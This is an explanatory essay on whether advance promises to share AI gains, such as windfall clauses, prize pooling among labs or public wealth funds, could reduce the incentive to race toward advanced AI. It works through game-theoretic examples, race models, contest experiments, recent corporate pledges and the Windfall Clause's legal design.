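# Promises to Share AI Gains as a Way to Lower the Stakes of an AI Race

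## What is a promise to share AI gains, and why would it slow a race?

A promise to share AI gains is a commitment by an AI company or a government, made before anyone has built very advanced AI, to give others part of the gains from it. The promise may cover money, company shares, use of the technology or a say in running it. Many advocates mainly want to spread a very large fortune fairly. A second purpose is to slow the race to build the AI. If competitors could count on a tolerable outcome even after losing, the argument goes, each would have less reason to rush, and an agreement to slow down would be more likely to last.

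### Why rivals race, and what speed costs

An AI race is a competition to be the first to build very advanced AI, in which going faster raises both the chance of winning and the risk of disaster. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list some advantages of being first that also exist in other industries: the first company can patent its inventions or keep them secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and buy up scarce hardware, data and researchers before others do. They also concede that latecomers often do better, because they can copy the front-runner's research and wait for the rules to settle. Their analysis covers only the more pessimistic cases, where being first brings some advantage.

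AI also differs from most products in that better models help build their successors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models this feedback during a "takeoff period", which runs from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. With the same amount of compute (chips, data centres and electricity), research goes ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, and the first half of the progress takes about 15 of them. A lab following the same path three months behind would therefore be only halfway through when the leader finished. Gan presents these figures as a scenario, based partly on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and they should not be read as estimates. They show how a modest lead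 could become a much larger one.

Speed reduces safety in two ways in this model. Capability research and safety research use the same chips, and a lab at full speed gives half its compute to capability research and 5% to safety research. Safety knowledge also takes calendar time to build up, so a lab that hurries reaches dangerous capability levels with less of it. Whatever a lab learns now protects every later AI model, and a year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts the danger at each later capability level to a little over a third of what it would have been.

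Slowing down also has a risk, though, because a slower lab keeps risky models in use for longer. If that exposure were the only source of danger, and the danger per year were constant, slowing down would increase the total risk.

Because a catastrophe would also harm its rivals and everyone else, a lab weighs only part of the danger it adds by rushing. All the labs might prefer a slower race while each speeds up. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem. The obvious remedy is an agreement that each lab will go slower, or spend more on safety, than it would choose for its own advantage. But a lab may defect, breaking the agreement to gain ground. The temptation to defect depends largely on the stakes, the gap between what the winner gets and what a loser gets.

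### Fixing the shares before anyone knows who wins

A calculation with arbitrary numbers shows the mechanism. Two evenly matched labs have agreed to go slowly. The winner will earn 100 and the loser nothing, and a disaster would leave both with nothing. If both keep to the agreement, there is no disaster and each has an even chance of winning, so each earns 50 on average. A lab that secretly speeds up raises its chance of finishing first to 80%, but creates a 25% chance of disaster. It then earns 0.75 × 0.8 × 100, or 60, on average, so it does better by breaking the agreement even when it fully accounts for its own risk of ruin.

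Now suppose both labs promised at the outset that the winner would give 30 to the loser. Keeping to the agreement is still worth 50, an even chance of 70 or 30. Defecting is worth 0.75 × (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30), or 46.5, so each lab does better to hold back. Extra speed now gains a lab less than before, because the gap between winning and losing has fallen from 100 to 40. It also risks the 30 that the lab would otherwise have received even if it lost.

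A promise to share AI gains is a form of insurance, and like fire insurance, it makes most sense before the outcome is known. While neither lab knows whether it will win, both can see it as fair to give up part of a possible victory for protection against a possible loss. A lab that already expects to win doesn't think it needs that protection, so the leader is harder to sign up than a laggard. The insurance also depends on the winner keeping its promise. That is doubtful if the winner ends up with a decisive advantage, a lead so large that no rival, court or coalition can compel it to do anything.

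### What the promiser shares, and with whom

These promises differ in what is shared, who makes them, and to whom. Some of the combinations below are current proposals, and others are only possibilities.

| What is shared | Firm to public | Firm to firm | State to state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | A windfall clause | A cut of the winner's profits for rival labs | Transfers from the winning state's AI revenue |
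| Ownership | Shares placed in a public fund or given to a government | Labs holding shares in one another | One state's fund holding stakes in another's labs |
| Access to technology | Free or cheap use of models | Published or licensed research | Exports of models, chips or know-how |
| A say in decisions | Public seats on a governing board | A rival's vote on when to train or release a model | A joint body that directs the most advanced systems |

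Under the windfall clause in the first row, a firm commits in advance to give away a set share of its profits if they become extremely large.

Most of the upper rows describe benefit sharing, in which others receive money, goods or access, and power stays roughly where it was. The bottom row describes control sharing, which gives others a say over advanced AI or capabilities that change the balance of power. Access and company shares can be either kind. Cheap use of a medical model is a benefit, but the means to build or run a militarily useful system changes what the recipient can do to the giver. Likewise, only some shares carry votes. Cullen O'Keefe, who led the early work on the windfall clause at the Centre for the Governance of AI, drew this distinction in a 2019 talk. He said the clause dealt with the benefits of AI and did not address who should control it, though he thought shared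 control was well worth studying.

The "firm to public" column holds the most developed promises, but it fits the race argument worst. Suppose the winner in the example above gives its 30 to the public instead of to the losing lab. If the labs care only about their own earnings, keeping to the agreement is worth 35 and defecting 42. Both figures are 30% lower than with no promise, so defection is proportionally just as attractive. The gift makes winning less lucrative, but it makes losing better only for a lab that cares about the public's gain. A lab that valued a dollar to the public as highly as a dollar to itself would get 65 from holding back and 64.5 from defecting, so it would narrowly prefer to keep its word. A lab that valued the public's dollar at half its own would still defect.

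How much real labs care is an open question. Askell and colleagues think it implausible that companies pursue only profit, because the people who run, fund and staff AI firms have views about the effects of their products. They treat the pure profit-seeker as a worst case. For states, the answer depends on who would benefit from the promise. A government might be reassured by payments to its own citizens, but very little by a fund that spends its money in the rival's country.

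Recent corporate pledges leave rivals out. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a new fund in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). Subject to stockholder approval, the company commits 5% of its shares to the fund, and the board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The money might go to nonprofits or directly to "specific populations", such as workers disrupted by AI.

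In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would hold a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay the returns to individuals, according to *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News. In July, UNN's *OpenAI пропонує передати адміністрації Трампа 5% акцій* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had offered the US government 5% of its shares to win the Trump administration's support.

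The companies say they are sharing with the public because of disruption to jobs and livelihoods, and under all of these plans a competitor who loses the race benefits only as a member of the public. The terms are also loose. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that the Anthropic pledge "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future". The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic keeps a good deal of discretion over the money. That weakens even the modest effect of making victory less lucrative, because a winner who decides where the money goes keeps some of its value.

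None of this counts against such pledges as a way to spread wealth, which is a separate aim and has to be judged separately. A fair distribution would probably start with the poor, but a pledge meant to calm a race has to benefit whoever might otherwise break the agreement, which may be the second-richest laboratory in the world. A tax passed after the winner has made its fortune could distribute the gains fairly, but it would come too late to slow the race unless the racers had expected it. Every extra dollar shared also makes the distribution somewhat fairer, but a payment too small to change the rival's choice does nothing to slow the race.

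### From the common good principle to the White House Accord

Sharing the gains fairly and slowing a race have been linked as aims from early on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom ended *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on the dangers of machines far cleverer than people, with what he called the common good principle. In O'Keefe's paraphrase, it holds that advanced AI should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. O'Keefe presented the windfall clause as a way of serving this principle. He worried that AI would favour the richest economies and lower the value of human labour, closing off the industrial route by which poorer countries have developed. He also feared that a few firms would dominate the market and charge high prices. He treated the effect on a race as an additional advantage, saying that working toward the principle internationally could credibly signal that the gains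 from cooperative development outweigh what a race might bring.

In a paper written at OpenAI, Askell and colleagues name five conditions that help competitors cooperate, meaning that each develops AI responsibly on the understanding that the others will too. The first is "High Trust". "Shared Upside" means large gains for everyone if all cooperate, and "Shared Downside" means large losses for everyone if nobody does. "Low Exposure" means that a company loses little if it cooperates and the others do not, and "Low Advantage" means that a company gains little by cheating on those who cooperate.

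A promise to pay the loser can be a case of Shared Upside if the parties would otherwise have divided the gains of a careful race very unequally. It more directly reduces exposure, because the company that held back and lost gets something, and advantage, because the company that cheated and won keeps less. It depends on trust rather than creating it, since the company that holds back must believe it will be paid. The paper does not recommend such payments. Its four strategies, which it does not present as a complete list, are to correct misconceptions about AI development, collaborate on shared research problems, open more of the work to oversight, and reward adherence to safety standards.

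The paper also raises a possible problem for any plan to divide a prize. AI development may be a perpetual contest to stay ahead, with no finish line. The "winner" would then be whoever is currently leading, and a promise that takes effect on victory would need some other trigger, such as a level of profit.

By late 2026 the leading American firms had signed a joint agreement on safety, but it does not cover how the gains from AI would be divided. President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers: internal controls on models during training and use,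 an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The signatories also agree to meet on common standards and say it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. The quoted text contains no term on sharing profit, ownership or access, and the layer-by-layer account in Business Standard's *US AI accord* mentions none.

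The accord also lacks the restraint that a sharing promise is supposed to protect. Its premise is that each company is "responsible for developing its own technology safely", and no company is asked to go slower than it would like. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. He concludes that in his model it would not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. Its audits could still lower the risk at a given speed if they lead the labs to put more effort into safety.

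Later meetings and agreements have covered other matters. On 3 December officials and the signatories set deadlines for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to have an internal team and an external auditor in place by the end of the year, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by that date. The report does not mention AI gains.

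The closest thing to such a promise between states is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November, which the United States signed with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. It aims to protect the technologies and infrastructure behind advanced AI and to reduce dependence on untrusted suppliers, and sets up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) mentions no commitment to share revenue, ownership or decisions. The declaration may well give the partners better access to technology, but they are already on the American side, and China did not sign.

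## How much less would rivals race if the loser were paid?

The example of the two equal labs can also show how large the payment to the loser has to be. The prize is still 100, and secretly racing still raises a lab's chance of winning to 80%, but it now adds a 20% chance of disaster instead of 25%.

Suppose the winner has promised the loser an amount L. Restraint is worth 50 on average, whatever L is. A lab that races avoids disaster with probability 0.8. If it does, it has a 0.8 chance of winning and keeping 100 − L, and a 0.2 chance of losing and receiving L. Racing is therefore worth 0.8 × (80 − 0.6L), or 64 − 0.48L, so restraint is the better choice once L exceeds about 29.

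That figure depends heavily on the chance of disaster:

| Added chance of disaster | Value of racing | Smallest payment that makes restraint as good |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64 − 0.48L | 29 |
| 5% | 76 − 0.57L | 46 |
| None | 80 − 0.6L | 50 (an equal split) |

Fear of disaster and the promised payment both discourage racing, so the payment has to be larger when the fear is smaller. A lab that put the added chance of disaster at 37.5% would hold back with no payment at all. Because each lab acts on its own estimate, one that trusts its safety methods needs a larger payment than an anxious rival does, even if the rival is right.

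The calculation also assumes that a lab values every dollar equally. A lab that cares more about its first dollars than its last would accept less. For example, if the value it placed on money grew with the square root of the amount, the 29 in the first row would fall to about 15.

Stopping a race already under way takes a larger payment than preventing one. If both labs are racing and each adds its own 20% chance of disaster, both survive with probability 0.64, and each expects 32 whatever the loser's payment, L. A lab that slowed down alone would win only one time in five and would expect 16 + 0.48L, which exceeds 32 only if L is above 33. A payment of 30 would therefore keep two careful labs careful, but it would not persuade either of two racing labs to slow down first.

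### When one racer is ahead

Real rivals are rarely equal, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman), a 2013 report that became a journal article in 2016, models teams of different ability. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

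A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 in a disaster. Here e is enmity, which runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose rivals know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the nearest laggard by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning is then worth at most s − Δ to the laggard, because its safety level is its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity. The laggard therefore prefers to stay behind as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader can raise its safety level to Δ/e, or to the maximum of 1 if that is lower, without giving the laggard a reason to overtake.

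With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving enmity to 0.25 raises safety to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%. The leader becomes more careful because the laggard has less to gain from a desperate attempt to win.

Enmity here is the fraction of the winner's value that a loser misses out on, so a payment from winner to loser lowers it. At an enmity of 0.5, losing is worth half as much as winning. If winning is worth 1 and the winner gives the loser a seventh of that, the winner keeps about 0.86 and the loser has about 0.64. The loser then has three quarters as much as the winner, so enmity falls to 0.25. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider payments. They suggest that teams build trust, share technology, merge or agree on common aims. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021)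 adds a windfall clause to the model, which also works by lowering enmity. Payments would lower enmity less where it comes from a team's fear of what its rival would do with the AI.

Averaged over all the leads that chance could produce, not just a lead of 0.2, the formula in Armstrong and colleagues gives a 42% risk of disaster for an enmity of 0.5 and 23% for 0.25, with two teams and a maximum capability of 1. If the maximum capability is only 0.1, cutting corners matters far more than ability, so a payment can do little. The same reduction in enmity then lowers the risk only from 93% to 87%.

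How much teams know about capabilities also matters. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1 choose complete safety, so there is no risk for a payment to remove. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this, finding that teams compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability and cut corners when they learn they are close. Public knowledge is worse than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, where a small lead nearly settles who wins. The paper also finds that a race is more dangerous if the eventual loser's carelessness affects safety too, whereas Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions.

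Sharing a prize with the rival also has a different effect from merely making the prize smaller. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds, with a small benefit in each round and a large prize at the end. Unsafe players move faster but risk a setback in which they lose everything. When the final prize far outweighs the benefits along the way and unsafe players move one and a half times as fast, everyone would be better off playing safe if the risk of a setback is above 33%, but players drift towards safe play only if it is above 78%. Neither threshold depends on the size of the prize, so long as it stays large. Giving part of the prize to outsiders would therefore leave the problem unchanged, which agrees with the earlier calculation for gifts to the public.

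### How much of the race comes from the prize

Gan's model of the takeoff period also includes a prize. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, every lab gets a business worth B, and one lab also wins a commercial prize worth Π. The prize share, π, is the fraction of the industry's final value that goes only to the winner, which is Π/(Π + NB) with N labs. Gan assumes three labs and a prize share of 0.50, so the winner gets 4B in total and each of the others gets B.

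Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. Racing labs settle on a share at which

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The symbols mean the following:

- V is the danger that one more month of delay would remove. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, H, which makes the probability of catastrophe 1 − e^(−H), where e is the base of natural logarithms. A V of 1% means that another month of delay lowers H by 0.01.
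- N is the number of labs, so N − 1 is the number of rivals from whom a faster lab can take the prize.
- r is the monthly discount rate, which is what a lab loses by waiting a month for its money. Gan sets it at 0.25%.
- κ (kappa) is the strength of the link between arriving early and winning. Gan's value is 0.075 per month, at which a lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time.
- π is the prize share.

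The right-hand side is the least danger that another month of delay must remove for a lab to accept it. Suppose a lab arrives one month sooner than planned. It gains r by not waiting and κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds of winning. Its own research accounts for only one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the month it saves adds V/N to the danger. Setting the total gain equal to the added danger and multiplying by N gives the formula.

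With Gan's numbers, Nr is 0.75% and the contest for the prize adds 7.5%, so the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. If a common rule bound every lab to the same research share, no lab could get ahead of the others, and the labs together would take all of the danger into account. The hurdle would then be r alone, or 0.25% a month.

In Gan's model, racing labs put half their compute into capability research and face a 75% probability of catastrophe. If they all followed the rule that was best for them as a group, they would cut that share to 0.06%, the takeoff period would lengthen from 18 months to 69, and the probability would fall to 6%. If the prize went to a lab chosen by lottery, so that speed no longer helped to win it, the probability would be 12%.

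### Pooling the prize

Gan does not model an agreement to share the prize, but one is easy to add to his formula. The following derivation is not his. Suppose the labs agree to split a fraction f of the prize equally among themselves, whoever wins.

1. The part that only the winner receives falls from Π to (1 − f)Π.
2. What every lab is sure to have, if there is no catastrophe, rises from B to B + fΠ/N.
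3. The industry's total value is still Π + NB, because the labs have only moved money among themselves.

Pooling a fraction f of the prize reduces the prize share from π = Π/(Π + NB) to (1 − f)π. Pooling half the prize therefore cuts the share from 0.50 to 0.25. Gan calculated a 49% probability of catastrophe for a prize share of 0.25, holding everything else fixed, though he did so for other reasons. Pooling the whole prize gives the same result as his lottery.

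| Part of the prize pooled | Prize share | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 19% | 0.41 | 25% | 22 months | 66% |
| Half | 0.25 | 8.4% | 29 months | 49% |
| All | 0 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule instead of pooling | 0.50 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 19% row comes from a case in which Gan lowered κ until the labs chose to spend 25% of their compute on research. Only the product of κ and π affects the hurdle, so cutting the prize share π by the same proportion has the same effect.

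Pooling half the prize lowers the winner's payoff from 4B to 3B and raises each loser's from B to 1.5B. It delays the end of the takeoff period by about 11 months and reduces the probability of catastrophe almost as much as the best common rule limited to a 12-month delay, which would leave that probability at 47%. Pooling the first half lowers the probability by 26 percentage points, and pooling the other half lowers it by another 37. All of these figures assume that the winner pays.

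Even complete pooling falls short of the common rule, because a catastrophe at one lab would wipe out all three businesses, but that lab would count only the loss of its own. With the prize fully pooled, the hurdle is Nr, or 0.75% a month, three times the hurdle under the common rule.

These two causes of racing reinforce each other. Gan puts the probability at 33% if each lab bears the whole cost of the danger from its own research but still competes for the full prize. Making labs answer for the harm they cause would therefore help considerably even without pooling, and doing both would help more than doing either alone.

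Labs also have to pool more to keep the race at the same speed when there are more competitors. If a fourth lab joins and B and Π stay the same, Gan's hurdle rises from 8.3% to 10.6%. By the same arithmetic, four labs would have to pool about a quarter of the prize to race no faster than three labs that pool nothing.

The division must also be equal, or at least fixed in advance. If the labs instead divided the pool according to each one's chance of winning when the gains arrived, each lab's average payoff would be exactly what it was without the pool, and it would race just as hard. A clause that rewarded the runner-up for finishing close behind would also keep some of the incentive to race.

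### Where Gan's numbers come from

Gan took the three labs, the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and assumed the prize share and the discount rate. He assumed that racing labs would put half their compute into capability research and solved for the κ that would make them do so, rather than estimating κ from any market. Impatience and the danger that labs impose on one another account for only 0.75 of the 8.3 points in the hurdle, and κ makes up the rest by construction. The prize's large role is therefore partly assumed. If labs race for reasons the model leaves out, such as pride or fear of a foreign government, pooling would achieve less than the table suggests.

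The assumed danger matters as much here as it did for the two equal labs. Gan treats 75% as the top of a range and repeats the exercise at 25%, where the common rule brings the probability down to 3.8%. Removing the contest then closes 69% of the gap between racing and the common rule, which would leave a fully pooled race at about 10%. At 75%, it closes 91% of the gap.

With a starting probability of 15%, removing the contest closes only 35% of the gap, and at about 11.8% it closes none. Below that level, impatience and disregard for the other labs' losses are enough to make each lab race at the assumed speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median probabilities of 5 to 10%, but argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than general estimates.

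He lists other limits. Each lab fixes its research share at the start and keeps it throughout, so no lab reacts when a rival pulls ahead. Safety research stays at 5% of compute. The labs' payoffs leave out customer revenue, which helps explain how they could almost stop capability research without hurting their business. The tiny research shares in the table are best read as showing only the direction of the change, since no company would plausibly go that low. If the takeoff period lasted less than about 13 months, no value of κ would make labs settle on the assumed racing speed. The labs' joint payoff also leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so even the common rule does not give the best speed for society.

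### Experiments with people

None of these figures comes from observing an AI lab. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the closest experiment, in which 338 people were paired online to play companies in an AI race. In each round, players chose between Safe, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them a step and a half and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won 100 units. A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of this rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

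The loser kept the small earnings from each round but received none of the prize. The researchers never varied that, so the experiment doesn't test whether paying the loser slows a race. It is still relevant to the calculation for two equal labs, which assumes that fear of disaster partly restrains them. The researchers predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. People may respond to the risk of disaster less smoothly than the calculation implies.

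The players responded more to each other. They were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. A payment to the loser ought to weaken both tendencies. But Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analysis after their main predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. The setback also harmed only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would harm the rival too. A simple, direct test would be to run the same game and have the winner in half of the pairs pass 30 of the 100 units to the loser.

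Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game, in which the loser again got no share of the prize. The seven models they tested differed widely in how they responded to rivals and to their position in the race. A model could repeat the rules correctly and still lose track of where the game stood, and changes in wording that left the rules the same could alter its choices. The results are a poor guide to what the people running a lab would do.

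Experiments on ordinary contests vary how the prize is divided, but they measure effort and include no risk of disaster. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, compared three designs of laboratory contest. In the first, the best performer took the whole prize. In the second, better performance raised a contestant's chance of winning the whole prize in a lottery. In the third, contestants shared the prize in proportion to performance. Effort was highest when the best performer took everything, as theory predicted.

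In an earlier version of the study (Sheremeta, Masters and Cason, 2012), contestants worked harder for the lottery than for the proportional shares, although in theory they should have worked equally hard. The chance of winning everything seems to have motivated them beyond its expected value. If AI labs respond the same way, a guaranteed share could reduce racing more than an expected-value calculation suggests. But the contestants were competing for small sums in a laboratory, and the result may not apply to companies deciding how much to spend on safety.

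Sharing can also bring more contestants into a race. In *Entry into winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010), people chose whether to compete. Proportional prizes attracted more entrants and produced more total achievement than a winner-take-all tournament, because weaker contestants were less discouraged and stronger ones performed just as well. A promise open to any AI lab might likewise keep a weak lab from dropping out of the race, and in Gan's model every extra lab makes the others go faster. Limiting the promise to labs near the front when they sign would reduce this problem.

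Contest theory gives another reason for care. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) models a leader and a follower who can both take risky moves, and allows a prize for the loser. The follower may gamble to catch up (the "Hail Mary" motive), and there is also a preemptive motive for gambling. In this model, a sponsor should give the whole prize to the winner only if its budget is small. Results about the best prizes don't carry over directly to safety agreements, because a contest sponsor usually wants more effort from the contestants, while the parties to a safety agreement want less.

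People also turn down payments that would leave them better off. In Kimbrough and Sheremeta's (2013) *Side-payments and the costs of conflict*, one player could offer another money to avoid a costly conflict. Theory predicts that responders will accept binding offers that strongly favour the proposer. Binding offers did reduce conflict, but 30% of responders rejected them, and the offers were more equal than predicted. Offers that the proposer could withdraw reduced conflict by less, although theory predicts that they would be worthless. In this experiment the payment was meant to prevent the conflict, whereas the loser of an AI race would have to collect from a rival that had already won.

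## How does a windfall clause work?

A windfall clause turns a firm's pledge to share extremely large profits into a contract. The idea goes back to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Windfall Clause*. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed it in *The Windfall Clause* in enough detail for lawyers to debate. They presented their terms as a sketch and wrote that they were "not very confident" that firms should adopt the clause.

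The contract is between a signatory and a distributor, and rival labs are not parties to it. The signatory builds or uses AI that could produce such profits. It could be a university or a state, but O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on private companies. The distributor receives the money and spends it for the public good.

### What the firm would owe

The short conference version, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), defines a windfall as profits that a firm could not earn without fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. That definition invites disputes about which profits came from AI. In the full report, O'Keefe and colleagues instead define a windfall by size, with a rough threshold of 1% of gross world product, the combined output of all the world's economies. They count a company's whole annual profit before income tax, including its subsidiaries' profit, whether or not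 it came from AI.

The proposal ties the profit threshold to world output instead of a fixed sum because a profit that looks astonishing today might look ordinary in a much larger economy. The clause is meant for a future in which AI may have made the economy grow unusually fast.

The payments work like income tax bands, with a higher rate on each further slice of profit:

| Slice of annual profit, as a share of world output | Share of that slice the firm gives away |
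|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a firm's profits equal 2% of world output. It owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output. It owes one hundredth of the next 0.9%, which is 0.009% of world output, and a fifth of the last 1%, which is 0.2%. The total is 0.209% of world output, or about 10.5% of the firm's profits.

The 1% rate matches what a typical Fortune 500 company gives to charity. O'Keefe and colleagues include it so that a firm gets used to paying while the sums are small, and because a firm that has paid under a contract will find it harder to tell a court that it never meant to be bound. The 20% rate is slightly below the 21% US corporate tax rate. Each rate applies only to the profits in its own bracket, so the total owed rises without sudden jumps and a firm always keeps more by earning more.

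### Who would owe anything today?

In 2018, when world output was $85.8 trillion, a company would have started paying once its profits passed $85.8 billion. By the report's figures, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned more than that, with $111 billion. It would have owed 1% of the excess, or about $250 million. Apple had the second-highest profits, at $59.5 billion, and would have owed nothing.

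The world economy has grown since then. With world output at a round $120 trillion, the schedule gives these payments:

| Annual profit before tax | Share of world output | Payment | Payment as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | 0.05% | None | 0% |
| $200 billion | 0.17% | $0.8 billion | 0.4% |
| $500 billion | 0.42% | $3.8 billion | 0.8% |
| $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion | 0.9% |
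| $2.4 trillion | 2% | $251 billion | 10.5% |
| $12 trillion | 10% | $2.2 trillion | 18% |

OpenAI and Anthropic would have owed nothing in 2025, the last full year, even if they had no costs, because neither had sales anywhere near the $120 billion threshold. The companies near it are the biggest technology firms, such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, and they would owe very little. If Nvidia earned $200 billion before tax in a year, it would owe $800 million, or 40 cents for every $100 of profit. No company is close to the $1.2 trillion at which the 20% rate begins.

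### Who receives the money, and who can sue

O'Keefe and colleagues outline three organizations that could distribute the windfall. A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts in fields such as public health and economics to make grants wherever they would do the most good. At least two managers might have to approve each grant, and no country could receive more than a set amount. A Windfall Trust would make every living person an equal beneficiary. An AI for Good Fund would pay specialist teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals.

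The distributor can sue a firm that fails to pay, because it is a party to the contract. American courts do not usually enforce a bare promise of a gift, but O'Keefe and colleagues see two ways round this. The distributor could promise something in return, such as publicising the firm's generosity, which would make the clause an ordinary contract. Or it could rely on a rule that makes a promise binding when others can be expected to act on it, which many states apply generously to charitable pledges. California and New York require that someone has actually acted on the promise, but setting up the distributor should count.

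The public has less power, because usually only a state attorney general can sue the managers of an American charity for misusing its money. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest that the fund's charter give an outside watchdog the right to sue. Under the Windfall Trust, every beneficiary could hold the trustees to account. A lab that slowed down and lost the race could sue only as one of eight billion beneficiaries, and only over how the trustees had managed the money.

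### Why directors may sign

Directors owe a duty to their company's shareholders, so a promise to give away billions could be challenged. O'Keefe and colleagues address this objection under the law of Delaware, where a large share of big American companies are incorporated. Delaware lets companies give to charity, and its courts apply the business judgment rule. Under that rule, judges don't second-guess directors who were informed, had no personal interest in the decision and reasonably believed that it would benefit the company, including by earning goodwill.

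Delaware courts also require gifts to be "reasonable", and they look to the federal tax code for guidance, which lets companies deduct donations of up to 10% of taxable income. The courts don't treat 10% as a strict limit. In *Sullivan v. Hammer* (1990), a Delaware court approved a settlement that included a museum donation worth either 7% or 15 to 17% of the company's net income, depending on the valuation, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision. In the illustrative schedule, payments pass 10% of profits when profits reach about 1.9% of world output, and they keep rising from there.

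O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should instead judge the clause by what the directors expected the promise to cost when they made it. They compare the promise to stock options. In 2005 Facebook, then valued at about $100 million, granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay at a company of that size, but the options were worth little when the board granted them.

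Shareholders would also have to act quickly. A Delaware court normally allows three years for a claim that directors breached their duty, counted from the signing, not the first payment. After that, a judge would be very reluctant to cancel a payment that an innocent distributor had a contractual right to receive. The authors admit that a court could depart from precedent because the contract is so novel. They also describe their reading of Chinese law, which urges companies to "bear social responsibilities", as preliminary.

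### Is signing still cheap?

The legal argument depends on the clause having a low expected cost, which O'Keefe and colleagues estimate using a hypothetical firm. In 2019, the firm has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would then owe $488 billion a year, which they assume continues forever. Discounting by 10% a year, because a payment far in the future weighs less than one due now, reduces this to $65 billion. Multiplying by the 1% chance leaves about $650 million, in 2010 dollars. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave in cash. The comparison understates how cheap the clause was, because Gilead's gift covered a single year and the $650 million covers every year to come.

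The result depends almost entirely on the date and the odds. The next table uses the same method for a firm that would earn 2% of a $120 trillion world output, and so owe $251 billion a year:

| Years until payments begin | Cost of signing now, at a 1% chance | Cost of signing now, at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | $0.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 20 | $3.0 billion | $30 billion |
| 10 | $8.7 billion | $87 billion |
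| 5 | $15 billion | $148 billion |

A lab that estimates it has a 10% chance of such profits in ten years faces a cost of $87 billion, about 260 times that of a lab with a 1% chance in 41 years. No board could describe that as ordinary philanthropy. The clause would still take only about a tenth of the windfall, but the more a company's market value already depends on hopes of enormous AI profits, the more of that tenth comes out of what its shareholders own today.

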